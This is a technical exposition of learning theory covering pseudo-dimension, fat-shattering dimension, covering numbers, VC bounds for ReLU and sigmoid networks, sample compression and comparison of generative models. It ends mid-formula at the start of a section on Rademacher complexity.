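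Baraud (2014), in *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of an empirical process*, calls such a class "weak VC-major" and gives explicit constants. His results imply that the expected largest gap for m independent examples is at most 10√(5d/m). *High-dimensional CLT* (2018) uses the same reduction. On a fixed sample, the level sets at a given level produce only finitely many labelings, so results about the maximum of finitely many averages also apply to an infinite class.

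To learn, the clinic needs uniform convergence of the losses as well as the outputs. If good vials are labelled 0 and spoiled ones 1, the absolute loss is f(x) for a good vial and 1 − f(x) for a spoiled one. The loss exceeds u on good vials hotter than one cutoff and on spoiled vials cooler than another. A shattered set can contain at most one vial of each kind, so the VC dimension is at most 2 at every level u. By Baraud's bound, the expected largest gap is at most 0.1 with 100,000 vials.

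Labels between 0 and 1, such as the measured fraction of vaccine that has degraded, require an extra step because the bound for shared levels does not apply directly. The loss |f(x) − y| exceeds u if f(x) > y + u or f(x) < y − u. These thresholds depend on y, so a single level of the loss corresponds to different levels of f at different points.

Rounding every output down to a multiple of 1/K solves this and changes each loss by at most 1/K. A rounded increasing function has at most K upward steps, so such functions can produce at most C(N + K, K) patterns of values on N points. For K = 10 and the 20,000 points in two samples of 10,000, this is about 2.8 × 10^36 patterns, compared with 11^20,000 for arbitrary functions. By Hoeffding's inequality, each pattern has a gap above 0.15 between the two samples with probability at most 2.8 × 10^(−49), so by the union bound, the probability that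 any pattern has such a gap is at most about 8 × 10^(−13). For any fixed K, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with the sample size, so a large enough sample allows a K that makes the rounding error as small as desired. Increasing functions are therefore agnostically learnable with any labels between 0 and 1, despite their infinite pseudo-dimension.

### What finite pseudo-dimension guarantees

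Pollard proved that a class of bounded functions with finite pseudo-dimension has uniform convergence under every distribution. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) applies this theorem to choosing settings such as those that control a network's architecture or training.

One proof for real outputs counts approximating functions instead of labelings. For functions with values in [0, B] and pseudo-dimension d, Anthony and Bartlett show that fewer than (emB/(εd))^d functions suffice to approximate every function in the class to within ε at each of m ≥ d points. For the logistic curves, with d = 2, m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.8 × 10^10 functions. A union bound over them works as it does for a finite list of labelings, except for the approximation error.

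Baraud's bound gives the same conclusion without an extra logarithm, since the VC dimension at a shared level never exceeds the pseudo-dimension. As before, learning requires bounded losses. *Learning Complexity Dimensions for a Continuous-Time Control System* (Kuusela, Ocone and Sontag, 2004) defines the pseudo-dimension of a class with respect to a loss by applying thresholds to the losses instead of the outputs.

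For the absolute loss and labels between 0 and 1, this dimension is less than 5d. Whether the loss on one example exceeds its threshold depends on two comparisons of f(x) with fixed numbers. So m examples give 2m comparisons, which have at most (2em/d)^d joint outcomes by the Sauer-Shelah lemma. At m = 5d this bound is about 27^d, but shattering requires 2^(5d) = 32^d outcomes, so no set of 5d or more examples can be shattered.

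Substituting 5d into Baraud's bound, and adding a standard term for the confidence level, gives the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap between sample loss and true loss of at most

50√(d/m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

ERM therefore succeeds in the agnostic setting with on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same rate as for two-valued functions. If the losses lie between 0 and B, the number of examples grows by a factor of B². The guarantee does not cover unbounded losses such as the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer approaches zero.

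The converse is false. As Kuusela and colleagues note, some learnable classes have infinite pseudo-dimension, and the increasing functions are one. With labels of 0 and 1, the logistic curves also have dimension at most 2 for the absolute loss. Baraud's bound therefore gives a sample size of 100,000 vials for both classes, although the pseudo-dimension is at most 2 for the logistic curves and infinite for the increasing functions.

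### No sense of scale

The pseudo-dimension can be infinite for a learnable class because it counts differences of any size. In the construction for increasing functions on d points, each value is 1/(2d) from its threshold. With 1,000 points, this distance is 0.0005, which is too small to matter to a learner that needs an accuracy of 0.05.

Dividing every output by a million leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged, since we can divide the thresholds by a million too. The class of all functions from an infinite set to the two values 0 and 0.000001 has infinite pseudo-dimension. But if the targets also lie between 0 and 0.000001, always predicting 0 requires no data and has an error of at most 0.000001.

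Multiplying the outputs by a million does not change the dimension d either. But if the targets grow by the same factor, the bound gives a trillion times as many examples for the same absolute accuracy, because it also depends on the range B. The fat-shattering dimension itself depends on scale, because it requires a margin around each threshold.

### From signs to outputs in neural networks

For neural networks, VC-dimension bounds on the sign class also give pseudo-dimension bounds, with only a small change to the network. Suppose a network computes f(x), and a new threshold unit takes f(x) and an extra input t. If the unit has weights 1 on f(x) and −1 on t, and no offset, it outputs 1 exactly when f(x) > t. The larger network can therefore compute the region under the graph of any function the original network computes, so its VC dimension is at least the original network's pseudo-dimension.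 Anthony and Bartlett's version adds one input, one unit and two parameters. If the original output unit is linear, t can feed directly into it, which adds only one weight.

The pseudo-dimension of a network with a fixed architecture can exceed the VC dimension of its signs, although Bartlett and colleagues state that the two are equal. Consider the network f(x) = w₂ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + b₂, which has one hidden unit. Because f is monotone, its signs cannot form the pattern 1, 0, 1, and the VC dimension is 2. But the network pseudo-shatters the points 1, 2 and 3 with thresholds 1, 2 and 3. For example, 1.5 + 2 max(0, x − 2) takes the values 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, which are above, below and above the thresholds, and 2.5 − 2 max(0, 2 − x) takes the values 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which give the opposite pattern. Constants and other functions with one bend produce the remaining six patterns, so the pseudo-dimension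 is at least 3. The difference changes the bounds by at most a constant factor, because a few extra parameters barely affect them.

The hidden unit in this example is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Both bounds also hold for the pseudo-dimension. The dimension can exceed the number of weights, and it grows with depth even if the number of weights stays the same. The following table gives the known orders of growth for several types of hidden unit, with the number of pieces and their degree fixed. U is the number of units.

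| Hidden units | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Piecewise constant, such as thresholds | W log W |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLUs | between WL log(W/L) and WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial | at most WL² + WL log W, and at most WU |
| Standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | at most (WU)² |

### Counting regions

The upper bound for ReLUs comes from fixing the inputs and varying the weights. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output is w₃ max(0, w₁x) + w₄ max(0, w₂x). For a fixed x, the signs of w₁x and w₂x divide the space of possible weights into four regions. Within each region, the output is a polynomial in the weights: 0 if both w₁x and w₂x are negative, w₃w₁x if only the first is positive, w₄w₂x if only the second is, and w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x if both are.

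The general proof does this for m inputs at once.

1. In the first layer, the number that enters each unit is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. Divide the weight space into regions in which none of these numbers changes sign for any of the m inputs.

2. Within one region, every ReLU in the first layer is either on or off for each input, so its output is either a fixed polynomial or zero. The numbers that enter the second layer are therefore polynomials of degree at most 2. Use their signs to subdivide the region, and continue layer by layer.

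3. Bound the number of regions with a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren: m polynomials of degree at most D in n ≤ m variables have at most 2(2emD/n)^n patterns of signs. In layer i, the variables are all the weights up to that layer.

4. After the last hidden layer, the network's output on each input is a polynomial of degree at most L in each region. Apply the lemma once more to count the signs of the outputs, and multiply by the number of regions.

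If the network shatters the m inputs, the product must be at least 2^m. The exponents in the product add up to at most WL, so taking logarithms shows that m is at most of order WL log W.

The factor L arises because a weight in the first layer is a variable in the count for every later layer, while a weight in the last layer enters only once. The bound is therefore smaller for networks with most of their weights near the output. With threshold units, the outputs within a region are constant, so earlier weights do not enter the later counts and the factor L disappears. Yang and colleagues extend this count to the attention layers of transformers.

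The lower bound uses the network that stores a table of labels in the binary digits of its weights. An earlier version read one digit at a time, which gave a dimension of order WL. Bartlett and colleagues' version reads about ½ log₂(W/L) digits at a time, using a fixed number of layers for each block, which adds the logarithmic factor. They also show that this method cannot do better, because a ReLU network can determine whether every m-digit binary number is odd or even only if m is at most of order L log(W/L).

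### Sigmoids and sine waves

Region counting relies on a finite number of polynomial pieces, which the sigmoid does not have. Anthony and Bartlett prove a separate bound for networks of standard sigmoids: with W parameters and k units, the pseudo-dimension is at most

((W + 2)k)² + 11(W + 2)k log₂(18(W + 2)k²).

For a sigmoid network with 1,000 parameters and 50 units, this bound is about 2.5 billion. The explicit bound for a three-layer ReLU network of the same size is about 42,000. These are upper bounds, so the actual dimensions may be closer together. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the dimension of sigmoid networks as significantly worse than that of ReLU networks.

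The functions sin(ax), with one parameter a, have infinite pseudo-dimension because their signs shatter the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(d−1) for every d. Any sign pattern on these points can be produced by setting a = 2πc, where c is a binary fraction with one digit for each point in order, 0 for a positive sign and 1 for a negative one, followed by a final 1. Doubling x shifts the binary expansion of cx by one place. The digits before the binary point only add whole turns, and the first digit after it determines whether the sine is positive or negative.

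For the pattern negative, positive, negative on the points 1, 2 and 4, the digits are 1, 0, 1. Then c is 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875, and a is about 4.32. The three sines are about −0.92, 0.71 and −1.

Ignoring small differences helps with the increasing functions but not with the sines. We can instead use the points 1, 4, 16, … and put a spare digit after each digit of the pattern. Each spare digit is the opposite of the next pattern digit, except the last, which is 1 and ends the fraction. This keeps every sine at least 0.7 away from zero. If the points are labeled +1 or −1 by fair coin tosses, some function in the class has an absolute loss of at most 0.3 on every point, while any learner has an expected loss of at least 1 on each point it has not seen. With enough points, most new draws are unseen, so agnostic learning is impossible even though the class has only one parameter.

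The same problem can occur in a network whose activation function closely resembles the standard sigmoid. Anthony and Bartlett add a small multiple of z³e^(−z²) sin z to the sigmoid. The resulting function s(z) is smooth, still rises from 0 to 1, and can be as close to the sigmoid as desired. However, s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1 has the same sign as sin(ax) for positive a and x, so a network with one input and two such hidden units has infinite VC dimension. The finite bound for standard sigmoids therefore depends on their exact formula, not just on their shape.

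## Fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension adds a margin γ to the pseudo-dimension. A class F γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_d if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_d such that, for every way of labeling the points "above" or "below", some f in F has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at each point labeled "above" and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at each point labeled "below". The dimension at scale γ, written fat_γ, is the size of the largest set that F γ-shatters.

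The definition and results here use a margin of γ on each side of the threshold, as Alon and colleagues do. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) uses γ/2 on each side, so its scale γ corresponds to γ/2 here.

### Values at different scales

For the increasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], fat_γ is the integer part of 1/(2γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.1 and 50 at γ = 0.01. It is at least this large because the construction in the previous section shatters d points with a margin of 1/(2d). For the upper bound, let r and r′ be the thresholds at two neighboring points of a shattered set, with r at the left point. Some increasing function is at least r + γ at the left point and at most r′ − γ at the right one, so r′ ≥ r + 2γ. Since outputs lie between 0 and 1, the lowest threshold is at least γ and the highest is at most 1 − γ. Together, these inequalities give 2γd ≤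 1 for a shattered set of d points.

For linear functions w·x with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most R, fat_γ is at most (BR/γ)², however many coordinates the inputs have. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, credit this bound to Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor. To prove it, suppose the class γ-shatters x₁, …, x_d, and choose signs s₁, …, s_d, each +1 or −1. Some weight vector w puts the output above its threshold where sᵢ = +1 and below it where sᵢ = −1, and another, w′, does the opposite. Then sᵢ(w·xᵢ − w′·xᵢ) ≥ 2γ at every point, and adding up the points gives

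(w − w′)·(s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d) ≥ 2γd.

Since w − w′ has length at most 2B, the signed sum of the points has length at least γd/B for every choice of signs. If we choose the signs by fair coin flips, the squared length of that sum averages the sum of the points' squared lengths, which is at most dR². So for some choice of signs the length is at most R√d. Hence γd/B ≤ R√d, and d ≤ (BR/γ)².

With B = R = 1 and no limit on the number of coordinates, the perpendicular inputs from the earlier counterexample attain this bound by shattering 100 points with outputs of ±0.1. Without a limit on the weights, the margin makes no difference, because multiplying a function by a large enough number produces any margin. Attias and Kontorovich therefore find that linear functions of n inputs with an offset have fat_γ = n + 1 at every scale.

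A function is L-Lipschitz if its outputs at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. These functions γ-shatter a set only if its points are at least 2γ/L apart. For any two points in the set, some function must be at least γ above the threshold at the point with the higher threshold and at least γ below it at the other, so its outputs differ by at least 2γ. Conversely, any set with this spacing is γ-shattered. Values γ above and γ below a common threshold satisfy the Lipschitz condition on the set, and a Lipschitz function on part of a space always extends to the whole space with the same L. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) uses this extension to bound fat_γ by a packing number, the largest number of points that fit into the space at a given distance from one another.

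The packing number of the n-dimensional unit cube is (k + 1)^n, where k is the integer part of L/(2γ) and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. For L = 1 and γ = 0.1, the fat-shattering dimension is 6 on the unit interval and about 60 million on the ten-dimensional cube. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, prove that even a smaller class of L-Lipschitz functions has a fat-shattering dimension of order (L/γ)^n if it approximates all bounded L-Lipschitz functions to within γ.

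| Class | fat_γ at γ = 0.1 | fat_γ at γ = 0.01 | Pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions of n inputs with an offset, no limit on weights | n + 1 | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| Functions on 1, 2, 3, … with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e^(−x) | 1 | 3 | infinite |
| Increasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] | 5 | 50 | infinite |
| Linear functions, unlimited coordinates, weights and inputs of length at most 1 | 100 | 10,000 | infinite |
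| 1-Lipschitz functions from the three-dimensional cube to [0, 1] | 216 | 132,651 | infinite |
| All functions from an infinite set to [1/2, 1] | infinite | infinite | infinite |

fat_γ never decreases as γ shrinks, and its supremum over all γ > 0 is the pseudo-dimension. No fat_γ exceeds the pseudo-dimension, because a set shattered with a margin is also shattered without one. Conversely, suppose F pseudo-shatters d points, with one function for each of the 2^d patterns. Because there are finitely many functions and points, there is a smallest positive distance g between a threshold and an output above it. Raising every threshold by g/2 then gives a margin of g/2 on both sides, so fat_{g/2} is at least d.

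A class with infinite pseudo-dimension can therefore have finite fat_γ at every scale, or infinite fat_γ only at small scales. For example, the class of all functions from an infinite set to the values 0 and 0.000001 has fat_γ = 0 for γ above 0.0000005 and infinite fat_γ below.

A margin also limits how much separate thresholds can increase the dimension. For outputs between 0 and 1, Alon and colleagues show that fat_γ is at most 2⌈1/(2γ)⌉ − 1 times the dimension with one shared threshold and a margin of γ/2, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bound holds because many thresholds in a large shattered set must nearly coincide, and replacing them with a shared one still leaves a margin of γ/2. At γ = 0.1 the factor is 9, and for the increasing functions the shared-threshold dimension is 1 and fat_γ is 5.

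### Which classes are learnable

In work published in full in 1994, Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced the dimension to learning theory to study what they called probabilistic concepts. Here the labels are 0 or 1, and f(x) is the probability that the label is 1, like the clinic's probability of spoilage. They proved that learning requires fat_γ to be finite at every scale γ, but left open whether this condition is sufficient. Alon and colleagues proved that it is, even for agnostic learning with squared loss and labels anywhere between 0 and 1.

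Bartlett, Long and Williamson (1994), in *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, studied learning when labels are the values of a function in the class plus random noise. Under mild conditions on the noise, they proved that a class is learnable if and only if fat_γ is finite at every scale. This equivalence fails without noise, because some classes with infinite fat_γ are learnable from exact labels. Under slightly different conditions, which Gaussian noise satisfies, polynomially many examples suffice exactly when fat_γ grows polynomially in 1/γ. They also proved analogous results for agnostic learning.

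A variant of the no-free-lunch argument shows why agnostic learning needs a finite dimension. Suppose F γ-shatters a set much larger than the sample. Let the distribution pick points uniformly from this set, and label each point 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. On an unseen point, any prediction v between 0 and 1 has an expected absolute loss of ½v + ½(1 − v) = 1/2. But whatever the coins show, some function in F is at least rᵢ + γ at every point labeled 1 and at most rᵢ − γ at every point labeled 0. Averaged over the coin tosses, its loss at each point is at most

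½(1 − rᵢ − γ) + ½(rᵢ − γ) = 1/2 − γ.

Nearly every new point is absent from the training sample, so the learner's expected loss exceeds the best function's by almost γ. If fat_γ is infinite, this holds at every sample size, and no learner can guarantee an excess loss below γ.

### Covering numbers

The proof that a finite dimension suffices uses covering numbers. An α-cover of F on a sample is a set of functions, not necessarily in F, such that every f in F is within α of one of them at every point of the sample. The uniform covering number N(α, m) is the smallest number of functions enough to α-cover F on any sample of m points.

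For the constant functions between 0 and 1, N(0.1, m) is 5 for every m, because the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover. For the class of all functions from an infinite set to [0, 1], N(0.1, m) is 5^m, because the values at the m points vary independently and covering [0, 1] takes five values at each point.

To restore the union bound, take two samples of m examples and an α-cover on all 2m points. Let g be a member of the cover within α of f. Replacing f with g changes each sample average by at most α, so it changes the gap between the two averages by at most 2α. For outputs between 0 and 1, the gap for g exceeds ρ with probability at most 2e^(−mρ²/2), as in the binary proof. The probability that any f in F has a gap above ρ + 2α is therefore at most

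2N(α, 2m)e^(−mρ²/2).

This goes to zero as m grows, provided that the logarithm of the covering number grows more slowly than m.

The same cover works for losses. If f and g differ by at most α at a point, their absolute losses there differ by at most α, and their squared losses by at most 2α when outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1. So labels between 0 and 1 need no special treatment, unlike in the argument with shared levels.

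### Why a finite dimension keeps covers small

Alon and colleagues bound the covering number by generalizing the Sauer-Shelah lemma. For outputs between 0 and 1 and a fixed sample of m points, the argument has five steps.

1. Round. Round every output down to a multiple of α/2. The outputs then take only b different levels, where b is about 2/α.

2. Pick separated functions. Choose as many functions as possible such that any two differ by at least α at some point of the sample. Any function left out is within α of a chosen one, since otherwise we could add it, so the chosen functions form an α-cover. After rounding, any two of them still differ by at least two levels somewhere.

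3. Limit the shattered sets. Consider a set A of sample points with a level s(x) for each point. The rounded functions shatter the pair (A, s) if, for every pattern, one of them is at least one level above s(x) where the pattern has "above" and at least one level below it elsewhere. The original functions then shatter A with a margin of α/4, so A has at most d points, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale α/4. The number of such pairs is less than y = C(m,1)b + C(m,2)b² + … + C(m,d)b^d.

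4. Show that many separated functions shatter many pairs. Start with 2kmb² separated functions and divide them into kmb² couples. The two functions in each couple differ by at least two levels at some point. At least kb² couples must share such a point x, and at least 2k of these also share the same two levels at x, because there are fewer than b²/2 ways to choose two levels. This produces two groups of 2k functions, one with the lower level at x and the other with the higher. Functions in the same group agree at x, so they remain separated on the other m − 1 points. If both groups shatter the same pair (A, s), the whole collection also shatters A with x added. It therefore shatters at least twice as many pairs as 2k separated functions on m − 1 points must shatter.

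5. Repeat. After r rounds, 2(mb²)^r separated functions shatter at least 2^r pairs. Since fewer than y pairs are available, the cover from step 2 has fewer than 2(mb²)^r functions, where r is log₂ y rounded up.

The doubling in step 4 plays the same role as adding x to a shattered subset in the proof of the Sauer-Shelah lemma. Because log₂ y grows like d log m, the logarithm of the covering number grows at most like d(log m)². Alon and colleagues give the explicit bound

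N(α, m) ≤ 2(4m/α²)^(d log₂(2em/(dα))).

For the increasing functions with α = 0.1, d is the dimension at scale 0.025, which is 20. Two samples of a million examples contain 2,000,000 points, and the natural logarithm of the covering-number bound is about 9,200. For all functions into [0, 1], the logarithm of the covering number would be about 3.2 million. With ρ = 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality contributes an exponent of −20,000, so the probability that any increasing function has a gap above 0.4 is at most about e^(−10,800). With a tenth of the data, Hoeffding's exponent is only −2,000 and the probability bound is vacuous. The earlier count of rounded increasing functions needed only 10,000 examples in each sample, so the general argument requires far more examples than necessary when a class has more structure.

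### The exact scale of learning

Alon and colleagues' guarantee for a gap of ε uses the dimension at scale ε/24. The constant matters because the dimension can rise steeply as the scale shrinks. For agnostic learning to within ε, the same method gave a bound that uses the dimension at scale ε/192. *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (Bartlett and Long, 2023), a corrected version of a 1998 paper, raises that scale to ε/5. For Lipschitz functions on a ten-dimensional cube, this reduces the dimension in the bound by a factor of roughly 38.4^10, or about 7 × 10^15.

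Aiyer and colleagues determine the exact scale. For any class with bounded outputs and any γ > 0, they prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- the class is agnostically learnable to within γ with the absolute loss;
- sample averages converge uniformly to within 2γ of the true averages;
- fat_γ′ is finite for every γ′ above γ.

"To within γ" means that for any ε > 0, enough examples bring the excess loss down to γ + ε, and likewise for 2γ. Long proved in 2001 that the first and third conditions are equivalent. Bartlett and Long had left a gap of a factor of 2 between the necessary and sufficient scales for uniform convergence, and the new proof closes it.

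The class of all functions with values in [1/2, 1] illustrates the theorem. The fat-shattering dimension of this class is infinite up to γ = 1/4 and zero above, so the class is learnable to within 1/4, and sample averages come within 1/2 of the true averages. Always predicting 3/4 achieves an error within 1/4, but ERM does not guarantee this. If the correct value is always 1, ERM may return a function that equals 1 on the sample and 1/2 everywhere else, with an error close to 1/2.

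When fat_γ is finite at every scale, both limits are zero and ERM suffices. Otherwise a learner may have to use functions from outside the class. Bartlett and Long's method does this by building a cover for the training inputs and the new input together. It picks the member of the cover with the smallest loss on the first half of the training data and predicts that member's value at the new input. For the class with values in [1/2, 1], the cover can consist of the single constant 3/4.

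Earlier proofs lost a factor of 2 because, like step 2 above, they built covers from far-apart functions in the class. Aiyer and colleagues construct the cover directly. They assume all outputs lie within R of 0. For each function f, they label a point x as 1 if f(x) ≥ γ, as −1 if f(x) ≤ −γ, and leave it unlabeled otherwise. These partial labelings shatter at most d = fat_γ points. A theorem of Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran then gives a list of at most about m^(7d log m) complete labelings that includes, for every f, one that agrees with f's partial labeling at every labeled point.

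If the complete labeling gives x the label 1, then f(x) lies between −γ and R. If it gives x the label −1, then f(x) lies between −R and γ. Either interval has length R + γ, so its midpoint is within (R + γ)/2 of f(x). Repeating the procedure around each midpoint halves the gap between the accuracy and γ each time. With R = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the accuracies are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.125 and so on. Each round multiplies the size of the cover by at most m^(7d log m), so at any accuracy above γ, the logarithm of the size still grows no faster than (log m)².

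The direct cover also reduces the number of examples needed to get within γ + ε. Ignoring logarithms, Long's bound required on the order of d/ε³ examples and the new one requires d/ε², where d is the fat-shattering dimension just above scale γ. For ε = 0.01, the difference is a factor of about 100. Whether the remaining logarithms are necessary is an open question.

### How fast covering numbers grow

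Let γ* be the scale at which the dimension changes from infinite to finite, or 0 if it is finite at every scale. Aiyer and colleagues show that the growth of the covering number depends on how the cover's accuracy α compares with γ*.

| Accuracy of the cover | Growth of log N(α, m) |
|---|---|
| α below γ* | proportional to m |
| α between γ* and 2γ* | at most (log m)²; for some classes, nearly that fast |
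| α between 2γ* and 4γ* | at most (log m)²; the exact worst case is open |
| α above 4γ* | at most log m |

When α = γ*, the growth of the covering number depends on the class. If F consists of all functions from the positive integers to [−γ*, γ*], the zero function alone is a cover. But if the upper limit on the outputs falls toward its final value slowly enough as x increases, the logarithm of the covering number grows at least as fast as m/log m.

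In 1997 Alon and colleagues conjectured that the logarithm of the covering number grows as log m whenever fat_γ is finite at every scale. The result in the last row confirms the conjecture, because γ* is then 0 and every accuracy lies above 4γ*. For such classes the covering number grows polynomially with the sample size, as the number of labelings does in the binary case, but the exponent depends on α.

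The (log m)² in the second row comes from completing partial labelings. Attias and Kontorovich point out that some partial classes have VC dimension 1 even though every completion has infinite VC dimension. Several published proofs had wrongly assumed that a completion with the same VC dimension always exists. Aiyer and colleagues turn a partial class that is hard to complete into real-valued functions, using positive and negative outputs of size γ for the labels and 0 for the gaps. An accurate enough cover of these functions would complete the labelings, so it has to be large.

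### Compressing the sample

The proof of the last row uses sample compression. A compression scheme stores k of the m examples, and a fixed rule reconstructs a function from them. If outputs are rounded to b levels, the rule can reconstruct at most (mb)^k functions, which is polynomial in m when k is fixed. These functions form a cover if the reconstruction is accurate at every point of the sample. In Aiyer and colleagues' scheme, k depends on the product of the dimensions of the class and its dual, in which inputs and functions swap roles. The dual's dimension can be exponentially larger than that of the class.

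*An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) avoids the dual dimension by requiring accuracy only on average. For outputs and arbitrary labels between 0 and 1, the scheme reconstructs a function whose average squared loss on the sample is at most α above the smallest in the class. It stores at most a constant times d ln³(2/α) examples and extra bits, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to α. This bound does not depend on the sample size.

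The construction first chooses a function f* in the class with nearly the smallest loss. It then finds a few inputs such that any function in the class close to f* on them is also close to f* on at least 5/8 of the sample. The scheme stores rounded values of f* at these inputs, and the decoder goes through the class in a fixed order and picks the first function that fits them. The next round gives more weight to the examples where that function was inaccurate. After a number of rounds proportional to ln(1/α), the median of the chosen functions is close to f* on all but a fraction α²/64 of the sample. The remaining examples barely change the average loss, so larger samples do not need more rounds.

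The number of stored items must depend on α even when the dimension is 1. Suppose there is only one possible input and the labels are 0 or 1. The best prediction is the share of 1s, and a prediction that misses it by t has an excess squared loss of t². To keep the excess loss within α, the reconstruction must come within √α of the share, so the stored items must distinguish about 1/√α different shares. This takes on the order of log(1/α) items.

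Together, these results answer a question that Attias, Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi posed in 2024, by showing that a size proportional to the dimension is possible only with additional logarithmic factors. The scheme is an existence result and not a practical way to compress data, because its fixed ordering of the class may not be computable.

### Comparing generative models

Aiyer and colleagues apply their theorem to models that generate data, such as images. Let F be a class of tests that each assign a number to an image. The distance between a model and the true distribution is the largest difference, over all tests in F, between a test's average result on the model's images and its average on real ones. This is the total variation distance if F consists of all functions with values in [0, 1], and the Wasserstein-1 distance if F consists of all 1-Lipschitz functions.

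An evaluator knows two models exactly but has only a sample of real images. Estimating each model's distance from the truth is harder than picking one whose distance is at most c times the other's, plus a small error.

The evaluator can always achieve a factor of c = 3 by finding the test that best separates the two models, estimating its average on real images, and picking the model whose average is closer. Suppose this selects model A, but model B is better and is at distance D from the truth. On this test, B's average is within D of the real one, and so is A's, because A's is closer. The two averages therefore differ by at most 2D, and because this test separates the models best, the distance between the models is also at most 2D. By the triangle inequality, A is at most 3D from the truth. The evaluator estimates only one average, so the sample size does not depend on how rich F is.

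For bounded tests, Aiyer and colleagues prove that no intermediate guarantee exists between this one and full estimation. If fat_γ is finite at every scale, the evaluator can use a finite sample to estimate the distances and so pick a model at most slightly worse than the better one. If fat_γ is infinite at some scale, no factor below 3 is achievable for all models and true distributions. It may then be impossible to reliably rank two models at distances 0.1 and 0.29, whatever the sample size.

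The lower bound starts from a 2019 result on total variation distance, in which Bousquet, Kane and Moran proved that any factor below 3 requires a sample that grows at least like √N on a domain of N elements. Aiyer and colleagues reproduce this problem inside any class with infinite dimension at some scale. They draw many separate batches of points from a huge shattered set and treat each batch as one element. Shattering guarantees that for any group of batches, some test separates it from the rest, and uniform convergence limits how far apart two batches can be. These two estimates have to match almost exactly, so the proof would fail with the older bound, which was off by a factor of 2.

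Total variation has infinite dimension on an infinite domain, so it allows only the factor of 3. The Wasserstein-1 distance on a cube can be estimated, but the dimension of its tests grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. On a finite domain of N elements, every such distance can be estimated from on the order of N/ε² samples, which is too many to be practical when N is the number of possible images.

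### What the dimension leaves out

Like the VC dimension, fat_γ describes the worst distribution. Data with a simpler structure can be much easier to learn from. *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (2010) shows that fat_γ is at most 1.5(B²/γ² + k + 1) for linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, when all inputs lie within distance B of some k-dimensional subspace. Suppose the inputs have a million coordinates and length up to 10, but all lie within distance 1 of a five-dimensional subspace. At γ = 0.1, the bound based on length alone is 10,000 and the bound based on the number of coordinates is about a million, while the paper's bound is 159.

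The theorems also require bounded outputs. The functions f(x) = wx on [0, 1], where w can be any number, have fat_γ = 1 at every scale. But if the average input in the sample differs from the true average by even 0.001, the sample and true averages of f differ by 0.001|w|, which has no upper limit. Uniform convergence therefore fails at every scale unless |w| is bounded.

The fat-shattering dimension also does not determine the sample complexity as closely as the VC dimension does for binary classes. Bartlett and Long's bound on the number of examples is of order 1/ε² times the dimension at scale ε/5, times some logarithms. For the increasing functions, that dimension is about 2.5/ε, so the bound grows like 1/ε³, although Baraud's argument gives 1/ε² for labels of 0 and 1. For linear functions with weights and inputs of length at most 1, the bound grows like 1/ε⁴, although 1/ε² examples are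 enough. Rademacher complexity gives the better rate directly.

A finite fat-shattering dimension does not provide a fast algorithm. Alon and colleagues leave computing time out of their analysis, and Bartlett and Long's learner builds a new cover for every prediction. In the example with two million points, the bound on the cover's size was about e^9,200 functions. Some classes allow fast learning for other reasons. For Lipschitz functions, Hong and colleagues average the labels of nearby examples and take the midpoint between the upper and lower limits that the Lipschitz condition imposes. This method requires no training, and they prove that it recovers the true function from noisy labels. However, in their test on smooth functions of two variables with 50 noise-free examples, it was less accurate than a small ReLU network, with a mean squared error of 0.0026 against 0.00006.

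## Rademacher complexity and bounds from the size of the weights

For linear functions with bounded weights, the bounds based on fat_γ require about 1/ε⁴ examples, while bounds based on Rademacher complexity require only about 1/ε². Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the actual sample.

Given inputs x₁, …, x_m, toss a fair coin for each one to choose a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on the sample S is

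Rad_S(F) = E sup (1/m)(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_m f(x_m)),

where sup is the largest value over all f in F, and E is the average over the coin tosses. A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. The class of all functions with values in [−1, 1] has complexity 1 if the inputs are distinct, because some function matches every sign. For the constants between −1 and 1 it is about 0.8/√m, or 0.008 for 10,000 examples.

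Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) worked out many of the properties of Rademacher complexity in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. Their definition adds an absolute value and a factor of 2, so their constants differ from those here.

### The generalization bound

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and let ℓ∘F be the class of losses, with one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each f in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

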